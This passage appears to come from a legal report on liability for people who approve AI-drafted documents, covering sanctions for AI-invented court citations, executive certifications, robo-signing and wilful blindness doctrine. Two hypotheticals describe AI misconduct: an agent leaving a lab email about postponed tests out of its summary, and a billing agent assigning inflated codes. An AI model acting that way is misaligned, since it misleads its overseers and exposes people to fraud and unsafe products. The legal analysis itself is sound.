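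The warning has had limited effect. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, which concerned facts rather than law, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case and asked it for "the most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write. The Court of Appeal left the attacker's sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A witness statement is supposed to be the witness's own account, and a witness may find it hard to object to a more moving version of something that really happened.

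Some signers may not realise they are relying on AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior Crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search.

### How courts divide the blame

US federal courts often require an out-of-state lawyer to appear with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to that court who also signs the filings. Local counsel is in much the same position as someone who approves an AI agent's work, because someone else produces a finished draft and asks for a signature, often just before the deadline.

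In *Lifetime Well*, the Pennsylvania local counsel had not read the case law and, as Judge Kearney put it, "simply signed his name". Instead of checking the citations herself, the lead counsel in New York had asked a new law clerk to "double confirm" them, and the clerk had used AI. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a federal case in Kansas, five lawyers signed briefs containing invented citations and quotations. Only one had used AI, and the new lead counsel had never looked at the briefs, but the court held that all five had violated Rule 11(b). In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over AI citation errors in a brief but fined only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

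The table lists the penalties in these cases and in two others from Judge Kearney's survey of earlier rulings. The figures for *Lifetime Well* and *Lexos* come partly from Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse* (2026) and Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026).

| Ruling | Lawyer responsible for the draft | Others who signed or supervised |
|---|---|---|
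| *Lifetime Well*, Pennsylvania, January 2026 | $4,000 | local counsel: no fine, but had to send the ruling and his new AI policy to a lawyers' group |
| *Lexos*, Kansas, February 2026 | $5,000, loss of admission to the court, disciplinary referral | lead counsel who never looked: $3,000; a partner who worked on a different brief: $3,000; local counsel who read the briefs but did not check citations: also sanctioned; a fifth lawyer: no further sanction |
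| Delaware federal order | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers | local counsel who received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility: no fine |
| Judge Rankin | $3,000 and removal from the case | two supervisors who relied on the drafter's reputation: $1,000 each |
| Judge Slaughter | $3,000 for a drafter who did not disclose using ChatGPT | co-counsel who skipped their usual check: $10,000 |

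Courts usually fine the drafter most, although Judge Slaughter's ruling shows that the signer can pay more. They are often lenient with local counsel, but they rarely say that the other signers did nothing wrong. What signers do after the problem is discovered also matters. The Pennsylvania local counsel took a course on AI and arranged to receive future drafts at least 48 hours before the deadline, with copies of every authority.

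People who approve an agent's work should be cautious about relying on this leniency. Local counsel benefited from having another lawyer to share the blame. A court cannot fine an agent, so the obvious people to fine are the person who set it up and the person who signed.

Fines have also risen. Judges typically imposed $1,500 to $5,000 in early 2025, but by December an Oregon court had fined one lawyer $15,500, and an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay their opponents' lawyers a combined $59,500 (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025).

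Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion that contained false quotations, and Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that named parties who were not in the case. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT on the opinion and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on the order. Both courts had published the drafts before the usual review. Rule 11 does not apply to judges' own orders, but both judges tightened their procedures.

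One response is to make the promise more specific. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports. Rule 11 arguably requires this check already, but a lawyer who has to state in each filing that they did it is more likely to notice if they haven't.

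### What the count of cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of these cases. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from a reported 2,184 on 10 October. About 60% of the US cases to June 2026 involved people representing themselves, and about 40% involved lawyers.

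Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, but it also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. In one Missouri case on the list, the court first rejected a lawyer's explanation that typing errors and poor eyesight had caused the false citations, but later accepted a technical audit that pointed to a human source. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, similarly warns that a smaller British collection mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed errors.

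More seriously, the database can include only errors that somebody caught and a court wrote about. In *Lifetime Well*, the opposing lawyers flagged one false quotation, while the judge's staff found eight faulty citations. In a California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the opposing lawyers seem to have missed the fabricated citations until the court raised them. The court fined the offending lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the opponents their fees, partly for this reason, according to the ABA Journal. Many fake citations have presumably got past both the opponent and the judge.

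*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) used a better method to study scientific papers. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 were invented. A similar audit of court filings would show how common the problem is, which the database cannot show because it does not record how many filings were accurate.

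For the same reason, the database does not show who makes the most errors. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found that about 90% of the firms in 114 US cases were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Lawyers at small firms may have less help with checking. But small firms are also very common, and large firms may be better at correcting errors before a judge writes about them.

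The trend is also uncertain. Charlotin's database lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools, which is plausible. But the database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of those cases must be from earlier quarters, and the recent totals will probably keep rising. Better tools may also leave errors that are harder to catch, such as citing a real case that does not quite support the argument.

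Charlotin does not think there are many cases, "all things considered". He may be right, but his database can only give a minimum count.

### Executives who certify company accounts

No chief executive can personally check every figure in a large company's annual report, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, treats delegation differently from Rule 11. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that reports to the SEC, the US securities regulator, to give two certificates with each annual and quarterly report.

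Under section 302, the officers certify that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no important false statement and presents the company's finances fairly. They also certify that they set up controls to bring important information to them and evaluated whether those controls work. They can rely on other people's checks but must vouch for the system of checking. The SEC enforces this certification through civil cases. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the SEC can sue officers who certify false reports as well as those who fail to certify, and that officers need a sufficient basis for believing what they sign.

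The section 906 certificate is shorter, and its wording is stricter because it omits "based on my knowledge". The officers state that the report complies with the law and presents the company's finances fairly. But section 906 is a criminal provision, and an officer is guilty only if they knew that the report did not meet those requirements. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was also wilful.

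An officer who signs carelessly may therefore face a civil case over the first certificate, but has not committed a crime by signing the second unless prosecutors can prove knowledge through wilful blindness. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with its accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

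Section 302 is probably a better model than Rule 11 for a company whose agents produce thousands of certificates. One officer cannot check them all but can be responsible for whether the checks work, which requires evaluating those checks rather than assuming that the agents are accurate.

### Robo-signing

In many US states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home. It often proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by an employee who claims personal knowledge of the loan records. As defaults rose after 2007, mortgage companies had small teams sign these affidavits in bulk, a practice that became known as robo-signing. One GMAC Mortgage employee testified that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute during normal working hours. He usually did not read the whole affidavit or check the records behind it, and he did not sign in front of the notary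 who certified that he had.

An employee who swears to personal knowledge of a loan file without having opened it has made a false statement, even if every number is correct. The lenders argued that these were technical faults because the borrowers had stopped paying, as they often had. In a Maine case that relied on one of the GMAC employee's affidavits, the judge found bad faith and ordered the lender's side to pay some of the homeowner's legal costs.

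In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. About $1.5 billion of it was for payments to people who had lost their homes. The total covered other abuses, such as mishandled requests for loan relief, as well as the signing of unread documents. The settlement also required people who sign affidavits to review the evidence first.

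The settlement put most of the cost on the companies rather than on the employees who signed. This seems fair, since the companies had set a pace that made reading impossible. A company that gives an employee hundreds of AI-drafted certificates a day would repeat their mistake. But prosecutors pursued some individuals for forgery. The founder of DocX, a company that prepared mortgage papers, went to prison after its employees signed documents in other people's names.

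### The manager's testing certificate

Rule 11 does not apply to the helmet certificate, but the due-care standard in product-safety law is similar. The manager needs to find out whether a suitable laboratory tested this year's model and whether it passed, but does not have to repeat the tests or know how to do them.

The manager can start with the certificate, which federal law requires to give the dates and places of manufacture and testing. If the agent copied the test date from last year's report, the certificate will give a test date earlier than the helmets' manufacture date. This is not necessarily an error, because an importer can sometimes rely on earlier tests of an unchanged design, but it is a good reason to open the attached report, which names last year's model. A manager who is still unsure can telephone the laboratory, much as the law clerk in *Business Guides* telephoned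 the businesses in the directory.

Asking the agent whether it has checked would not be enough, because its assurance deserves no more weight than a law clerk's. The lead counsel in *Lifetime Well* had her law clerk's assurance that the citations were correct, but Judge Kearney held that she still had to check them herself.

Once the manager knows that nobody has tested this year's model, they should not sign. Rule 11(b)(3) sometimes allows a lawyer who lacks evidence for a claim to tell the court that the evidence will probably turn up later. The helmet certificate has no such option, so the importer must first have this year's model tested or show that last year's results still apply because no design change affects safety.

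## When does the law treat not checking as knowing?

A person who strongly suspects that a document is false, and deliberately avoids finding out, usually counts as knowing that it is false. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. It matters most in criminal law, because many serious offences require knowledge, including the false helmet certificate offence, which carries up to five years in prison. The suspicion normally has to concern the particular document being signed, so someone who approves an AI draft unread because they trust it is not wilfully blind, even if they know that agents sometimes make mistakes.

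### The two-part test

The leading US definition comes from a dispute about deep fryers. The French company SEB had patented a home fryer whose outside stays cool. In 1997 the US firm Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any US patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the design.

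In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Pentalpha's customers to infringe SEB's patent. Inducement requires knowledge that the customers' sales were infringing, and eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that wilful blindness meets that requirement. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must personally think it highly probable that a fact is true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

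This is a stricter test than recklessness. The lower court had held Pentalpha liable for "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The justices rejected that standard because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and because indifference involves no effort to stay ignorant. But they thought the evidence met the stricter test too. Pentalpha's president held many US patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually carry no US patent markings. The Court could think of no reason to hide the copying from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

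An approver could misuse an AI reviewer in the same way. Suppose the helmet manager suspects that nobody has tested this year's model. The manager asks a second agent to check the certificate but gives it access only to last year's laboratory folder. The agent's clean report would protect the manager no better than the lawyer's letter protected Pentalpha.

### Other versions of the test

The modern US doctrine owes much to *United States v. Jewell*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1976. A stranger in Mexico had offered Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border. He noticed a hidden compartment behind the back seat but did not look inside, and it held 110 pounds of marijuana. The court upheld his conviction for knowingly importing the drug. In 2007, the same court decided *United States v. Heredia*. Heredia had driven her aunt's car with marijuana in the boot, and said she had become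 suspicious only on the highway, where it was unsafe to stop. The court upheld her conviction too, but accepted that a person is not wilfully blind if coercion, an emergency or the "lack of meaningful choice" explains why they did not look. A manager with ten minutes to clear three items might try to rely on that exception, but would probably fail because they could have left the certificate unsigned.

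English civil courts use the term "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who put a telescope to his blind eye at the Battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing an order to withdraw. In *The Star Sea* (2001), a marine insurance case, Lord Scott held that blind-eye knowledge requires a suspicion that is "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts". Otherwise, he reasoned, courts would be punishing negligence as if it were knowledge. For criminal cases, *Knowledge by Any Other Name* gives *Westminster CC v Croyalgrange* (1986) as the leading English authority. That case allows a court to find that a defendant knew something based on evidence that they deliberately shut their eyes to the obvious.

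| Rule | Suspicion required | Avoidance required |
|---|---|---|
| *Jewell* | awareness of a high probability | a conscious purpose to avoid the truth |
| *Model Penal Code*, section 2.02(7) | awareness of a high probability, unless the person actually believes the opposite | none |
| *Heredia* | belief in a high probability | a deliberate choice not to find out, whatever the motive |
| *Global-Tech* | belief in a high probability | deliberate actions |
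| *The Star Sea* | a firm suspicion about specific facts | a deliberate decision not to confirm it |

Unlike the other tests, the *Model Penal Code* does not require the person to have avoided finding out. In *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the philosopher and lawyer Alex Sarch argues that this makes the Code both too broad and too narrow. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that a suitcase contains drugs, and has no feasible way to check, counts as knowing under the Code, although Sarch considers them merely reckless. Someone who puts the chance at 30% or 40% and deliberately avoids looking inside does not count as knowing, although most people would call that wilful.

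The Code's exception for people who "actually believe" the opposite is also hard to apply. Simons, in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, gives the example of a man who thinks a package is 70% likely to contain drugs and yet believes that it doesn't, which borders on incoherence. An approver might similarly say, "I thought the certificate was probably wrong, but I believed the agent," and a jury would have reason to doubt that the approver held both beliefs.

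### Is wilful blindness as bad as knowledge?

Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that the wilfully blind are as blameworthy as those who know, which scholars call the equal-culpability thesis. Sarch illustrates it with the chief executive of a car company, who suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to raise the matter with him again, and not to discuss it with engineers who might know. If his ignorance were a defence, every executive would have an incentive to do the same.

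Simons, a criminal law professor at the University of California, Irvine, describes wilful blindness as recklessness plus a culpable reason for not finding out. The person is less certain than someone who knows, but their reason for staying uncertain makes them just as culpable. Simons has also defended the doctrine with a counterfactual test of whether the person would probably have gone ahead even if they had known. A manager who would have signed the helmet certificate even knowing the truth has shown as little concern for cyclists as one who knew it and signed.

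Justice Kennedy, the sole dissenter in the fryer case, wrote that "Willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover people they consider just as bad as those who know. He also doubted that such people are always just as bad, since a defence lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying on the witness stand may have a better reason than one who knowingly presents perjury. Simons gives a similar example from the philosopher Deborah Hellman, in which a doctor doesn't investigate whether a patient is reselling prescribed medicine, out of professional duty.

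In such cases, some federal courts require that the person avoided checking in order to preserve a defence in case of prosecution. That requirement would excuse too many approvers, because a manager who suspects that a certificate is false but wants to clear the queue before going home may never have thought about prosecution.

Sarch rejects the motive requirement and bases liability on a duty to inquire. According to the *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, he argues that wilfully ignorant people are as culpable as knowing ones when they culpably breach a "duty to reasonably inform oneself". The duty applies only when someone realises that what they are about to do may be criminal, and it requires them to take reasonable steps to find out first. This reasonableness standard suits approvals well because the effort needed to check varies so much. The helmet manager could have opened the attached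 report in less than a minute. An approver who could settle the question only by commissioning new laboratory tests has a better excuse for not investigating, but not for signing in the meantime.

### Simons's case against the doctrine in practice

Simons thinks some version of wilful blindness is justified in principle. But after researching hundreds of recent cases, he concludes that courts should narrow it sharply or stop using it until they have evidence that juries can apply it fairly.

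Judges almost never define the central term, "high probability", for juries. Simons argues that the drafters of the *Model Penal Code* must have meant more than 50%, since they used the weaker phrase "substantial risk" for recklessness, but a juror could easily settle on 20%. Judges also blur the line between knowledge and recklessness. In one export case, the trial judge told the jury it could find knowledge if the defendant had acted with "deliberate disregard" of a high probability that the exports were unlawful, which is close to the Code's wording for recklessness.

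Courts also disagree about what counts as avoidance. The federal appeals court in Chicago has held that "psychological avoidance" can be enough, meaning that the person only cut off their own curiosity. Its judges have struggled to distinguish this from simply not being curious. In a 2019 case they warned that the law does not require every defendant "to act like Curious George". Appeals courts often find mistakes in trial judges' instructions on wilful blindness but almost never reverse the conviction, usually because there was enough other evidence of knowledge.

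Most worryingly, experiments on how ordinary people apply the *Model Penal Code*'s mental states found that participants could not reliably tell knowledge from recklessness, and wilful blindness lies on the boundary between the two. They could reliably tell purpose from knowledge and recklessness from negligence. The experiments did not test wilful blindness itself, and an instruction about deliberate avoidance might give jurors something more concrete to look for. But a jury may not see the difference between an approver who took a careless risk and one who knew, especially if someone has been hurt.

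Simons admits that abolishing the doctrine could backfire, because judges might quietly loosen the definition of knowledge to convict the same people. Fairness, which also concerns him, can be an argument for or against the doctrine. Supporters want it for white-collar defendants who can set things up so they can deny knowledge, but prosecutors also use it often in drug cases, which fall disproportionately on Black and Latino defendants.

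### The four approvers

The manager who understood that the helmet certificate was false actually knew, so a prosecutor does not need to rely on wilful blindness. The manager who misread the test report was not wilfully blind, however careless the reading, because they suspected nothing.

The trusting manager deliberately chose not to read. This is not wilful blindness, because they were not avoiding a fact they thought probable. But conscious ignorance of this kind would defeat a plea of mistake about a contract.

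Whether the law would treat the suspicious manager as knowing depends on what they had heard and how they avoided checking. If a colleague said last week that the laboratory had postponed the tests, the manager probably believed that the certificate was more likely false than true. If the manager only half remembers a rumour from the spring, they may have been reckless at most. Leaving the attachment closed would probably count as avoidance under *Heredia*. It is less clear that this would be enough under *Global-Tech*, because the Supreme Court criticised the lower court's test for not requiring "active efforts". The manager could not argue that they made no such efforts if they had told the agent to leave test dates out of its summaries or asked the laboratory not to call.

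### Two hundred unread drafts

Wilful blindness is harder to apply to someone who approves drafts in bulk. Suppose a manager signs 200 of an agent's certificates unread, knowing that 3% of the agent's certificates contain a false statement and that the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of the 200 is false is 1 − 0.97^200, or about 99.8%, and the manager should expect about six false certificates. Even with 23 certificates, it is more likely than not that at least one is false.

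So the manager is practically certain of having signed something false, but thinks each certificate is 97% likely to be true. For a charge about one particular certificate, the relevant figure is the 3% chance that it is false, which is far below a high probability, and signing 199 others gives the manager no more reason to doubt that one.

The calculation changes if the manager signs a single statement that all 200 certificates are accurate. If errors are independent, that statement is 99.8% likely to be false, and a manager who knows the error rate can work this out. A company that replaces 200 separate approvals with one "approve all" button should therefore be careful about what the manager certifies by clicking it. If the agent filled in all 200 certificates from one template, however, they might all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that at least one is false could be as low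 as 3%.

Simons examined the same problem for physical injuries in a 2012 article, *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed*. A company that builds skyscrapers may be practically certain that some worker will eventually die on one of its sites, yet nobody thinks it kills knowingly. Simons argues that knowing you will harm a particular person is normally much worse than knowing that a large activity will harm someone, and that repeating a small, justified risk does not turn it into knowing harm. Similarly, under the American Law Institute's current summary of US tort law, a defendant's certainty that harm will occur makes the harm intentional only if it concerns a particular victim or a small group in a limited area.

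The argument protects the bulk approver from a finding of knowledge, but in one respect the approver compares badly with a builder. Some construction deaths happen despite every reasonable precaution, but if reading a certificate takes two minutes, the manager could read all 200 in less than seven hours and might well find most of the six false ones. The small risk has to be justified each time, and saving a day's work is a weak justification when the certificates concern safety equipment.

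Sarch's *Beyond Willful Ignorance* (2017) proposes extending the law further, so that people who repeatedly and recklessly let themselves stay ignorant would sometimes count as knowing, even if they made no conscious effort to avoid the truth. Sarch had in mind lawyers, accountants and other professionals whose clients commit fraud, but someone who habitually approves an AI's work without reading it is an obvious candidate. The proposal would apply only to approvers who were already reckless, so a manager with good reason to think the agent is accurate would not become liable just by using it often.

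### Error rates, disabled checkers and ignored warnings

Knowing a tool's overall error rate does not usually create the suspicion that wilful blindness requires, because the rate applies equally to true and false drafts. An error rate for a narrower set of cases can create that suspicion. If the manager knows that the agent gets most certificates wrong when a helmet's design has changed, and this helmet's design has changed, the manager has a reason to doubt this certificate.

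Switching off an automatic checker is deliberate, so it could satisfy the avoidance requirement, but it doesn't show what the manager suspected. The reason for switching it off is better evidence of that. Disabling a slow checker that has never found anything is a judgement about software, perhaps a bad one, but disabling it the day after it reports three missing laboratory tests looks much more like the chief executive telling his advisers not to mention emissions again.

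Whether ignoring a warning counts as knowing depends largely on how many false alarms the checker produces. If 30 of 1,000 certificates are false, and the checker flags 80% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones, it will flag 24 false certificates and about 49 true ones. A flagged certificate then has roughly a 33% chance of being false. Approving it unread is probably reckless, but on Simons's reading of "high probability" it is not wilful blindness. If the checker wrongly flags only 1% of the true certificates, the chance rises to 71%, and a manager who knew how reliable the flags were would be at serious risk of being found wilfully blind.

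A court would, however, look at what the manager believed rather than at the correct calculation. A manager who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may honestly believe the next one is false too. That defence is weaker when the warning is specific. The manager can learn little from a risk score of 71 about what might be wrong, but "test report names a different model" is the kind of targeted fact that Lord Scott had in mind.

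Sarch suggests that the degree of suspicion required may vary with circumstances such as how much harm is at stake. On that view, a one-in-three chance of inaccuracy might be enough for a helmet certificate but not for a stationery invoice. This is morally sensible, but approvers would find it harder to predict when they are breaking the law.

### Laws that require less than knowledge

Legislatures can avoid many of these difficulties by requiring less than actual knowledge. The most important US example is the False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government money. Violators owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, so a colleague who watches someone approve invoices without reading them has a financial reason to report it.

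The Act requires the person to act "knowingly", but defines this to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of whether the information is true. It does not require intent to defraud. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted these terms in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about pharmacies that had to report their "usual and customary" drug prices to government health programmes. One chain charged $10 for a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug in almost all its cash sales but apparently reported prices as high as $108. The pharmacies argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it their way. The Court unanimously held that whether they acted knowingly depended on what they themselves believed when they submitted the claims.

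The Court described deliberate ignorance as knowing there is a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to check whether it is true. Reckless disregard means being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false and submitting it anyway. Both require less suspicion than the "high probability" in *Global-Tech*, and reckless disregard does not require that the person avoided checking. If the importer sold its helmets to a federal agency, a manager who approved the invoice despite a warning that was right one time in three could easily be liable under the Act, but would have a good defence to a crime that requires knowledge.

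The law is less clear about an approver who trusts the draft. *SuperValu*'s focus on actual beliefs helps someone who honestly thought the claims were accurate. But the Court left open whether the Act also covers a risk so obvious that the person should have noticed it. An earlier appeals decision, *United States v. Krizek* (1997), suggests that it may. Krizek, a psychiatrist in Washington, D.C., did not review the bills that his wife and another employee submitted for his work. They often assumed a standard session length instead of asking him, and on some days billed for more than 24 hours. The court described reckless disregard as an extreme form of gross negligence and held Krizek liable because even a brief look at the bills would have exposed the problem. An AI agent that fills in a default billing code could produce the same kind of claim much faster.

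Some rules require even less. Rule 11 and the civil penalties for false product-safety certificates apply to people who merely failed to take reasonable care. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, senior managers can be convicted of minor food and drug offences without a guilty state of mind, if they had the authority to prevent the violation.

### Approvers of AI output

Courts have not settled how wilful blindness applies to people who approve AI output. The many rulings on invented citations offer little guidance, because Rule 11 does not require knowledge. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, lists wilful blindness among the ways to prove a defendant's state of mind in cases about generative AI, but says it is uncertain how prosecutors and courts will respond. One of its examples is the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors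 declined to charge the company but charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a video instead of watching the road. Because the charge was negligent homicide, they did not have to show that she knew or suspected anything.

A legal article on Mondaq describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that tells an AI agent to maximise its receipts without breaking the law. After several months, the agent starts assigning inflated billing codes. The article concludes that no human has "knowingly" committed health care fraud, a crime with a sentence of up to ten years, and that the staff were negligent at worst. That seems right as long as nobody suspects anything. But suppose a billing supervisor has to approve each batch, sees receipts jump by a third with no increase in patients, and tells the agent to stop attaching the medical records. A prosecutor could then argue wilful blindness on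 much the same grounds as in the fryer case. If the supervisor just kept approving the batches without opening a file, the criminal case would be weaker, but the government could still sue under the False Claims Act.

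## What does a company know when its AI drafts and an employee signs?

A company usually knows only what its people know. If an AI agent has seen a fact that no employee has, neither US nor English law has a settled way to treat the company as knowing it. This matters mainly for offences and civil claims that require knowledge, because many other rules penalise a company for carelessness regardless of what anyone knew.

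Suppose the laboratory emails the helmet importer to say it has postponed this year's tests. The agent retrieves the email while preparing the certificate but leaves it out of its summary for the manager, who trusts the draft and signs. The importer has now issued a false certificate, even though its own system contained the information showing it was false. But the manager never saw the email, and the agent is not a legal person with a state of mind that a court could examine.

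The gap is often narrower than this. If a quality-control assistant opened the email last week, a US court can treat that employee's knowledge as the company's. The case is more difficult when the laboratory's booking system sends the news straight to the AI agent and no employee sees it.

Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, an organisation has notice of a fact once due diligence would have brought it to the attention of the person handling the transaction. Due diligence here means following reasonable routines for passing on significant information. A company whose AI agent regularly leaves important emails out of its summaries would struggle to show that it had such routines. But this rule covers notice in commercial dealings, and criminal statutes that require knowledge rarely contain a similar one.

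### Employees' knowledge in US law

Lawyers use "attribution" to mean treating a person's act or knowledge as the company's own. Under US federal law, that person can be an employee of any rank. The Supreme Court established this for crimes in 1909, after the New York Central railroad's assistant traffic manager paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The Court upheld the railroad's conviction despite its objection that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. Connor Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, quotes the Court's rule that companies may be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents". The employee must have acted within their authority and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Court was talking about human agents, so the rule does not obviously extend to software.

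Some courts go further and add together what different employees know, a doctrine called collective knowledge. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single sum of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

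The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know". If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this invited the jury to convict it for poor internal communications. The appeals court replied that large companies routinely divide up knowledge, which made the instruction "not only proper but necessary".

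The case supports adding up employees' innocent fragments of knowledge less strongly than its reputation suggests. According to the opinion, a single teller took all the cheques and handed over all the cash each time, although Elliott's essay describes McDonough as spreading his transactions among different tellers so that none of them saw the total. There was also evidence that individuals knew the rule. A former teller testified that head teller Patricia Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". The jury nevertheless acquitted Murphy and another head teller of helping the bank break the law.

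The prosecution also had to prove that the bank acted wilfully, which pooled knowledge alone could not establish. The judge told the jurors to look for an employee who acted wilfully or for "flagrant organizational indifference", which they could assess from how the bank trained its staff and checked their compliance.

### Limits on adding knowledge together

The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to apply collective knowledge to the False Claims Act. The contractor SAIC had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials and promised to avoid conflicts of interest. The government said SAIC was also working for companies with a stake in the recycling. A jury found against SAIC, and the trial judge awarded about $6.5 million under the Act, including trebled damages and penalties.

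The D.C. Circuit threw out that part of the judgment because the trial judge had let the jury pool the knowledge of every employee. Quoting another court, it objected that this theory works by "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from people who may never have had any contact. Under that theory, a company with an adequate compliance system and honest staff could face triple damages for a communication failure. But the court also said that if a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, that may show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, which the Act treats as knowledge.

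This reasoning applies well to AI because it focuses on how the company set up its systems. An importer that configured its agent to leave laboratory emails out of summaries would struggle to defend itself. If the agent missed one email despite sensible settings and regular checks, the importer would have a good defence.

Elliott proposes a similar test for criminal cases. A court would use collective knowledge only when a company's internal controls could not take in the information the law requires the company to act on. In Elliott's example, an employee of a tax preparer files a return without realising it contains false information, while the colleague who knew is off sick. Under the broad doctrine, the firm could be guilty. Under Elliott's test, it would not be guilty if the lapse was inconsistent with both its policies and its usual practice. But inadequate controls are normally evidence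 of negligence, and a statute that requires knowledge was presumably meant to require more than negligence.

### The English route

English criminal law traditionally looked for knowledge much higher up the company. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Tesco had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but ran out of the reduced packets, and a customer had to pay the full price. The branch manager had failed to check the display. Tesco could avoid conviction by showing that it had taken due care and that the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords accepted that the manager was another person because he was one of hundreds of branch managers and not part of the company's "directing mind and will". That meant the board and perhaps a few senior people to whom it had delegated its powers.

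The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, took a more flexible approach in *Meridian* (1995). Two investment managers at Meridian, a fund company, had secretly used its money to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required Meridian to disclose the stake once it knew it had one, but the board did not know. Lord Hoffmann held that the senior investment manager's knowledge was enough, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by not telling its board what its traders were buying. Courts should therefore ask whose knowledge is meant to count as the company's under the particular rule.

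On that approach, a judge might read a certification statute as covering whatever the company's certification process turned up, including what its AI agent found. That would be a big step, since Lord Hoffmann was still choosing which person's knowledge counted as the company's. Criminal courts also remained cautious, and Osborne Clarke's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability to all offences* (2026) notes that they held even chief executives might lack the authority to count as the company.

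Parliament has now widened the group. A 2023 Act made companies guilty of certain economic crimes committed by their senior managers. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, makes an organisation guilty of any offence, economic or not, that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority.

A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing or organising all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to do so. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* expects courts to look at what the person actually does rather than their title. The company need not benefit from the crime and can be guilty even if it was the victim. A good compliance programme is no defence, although prosecutors will consider it when deciding whether to bring a case. According to Osborne Clarke, prosecutors had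 not brought a case even under the 2023 version of the test by July 2026, so nobody knows how far the test reaches. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* warns that criminal courts may interpret a manager's authority differently from civil courts.

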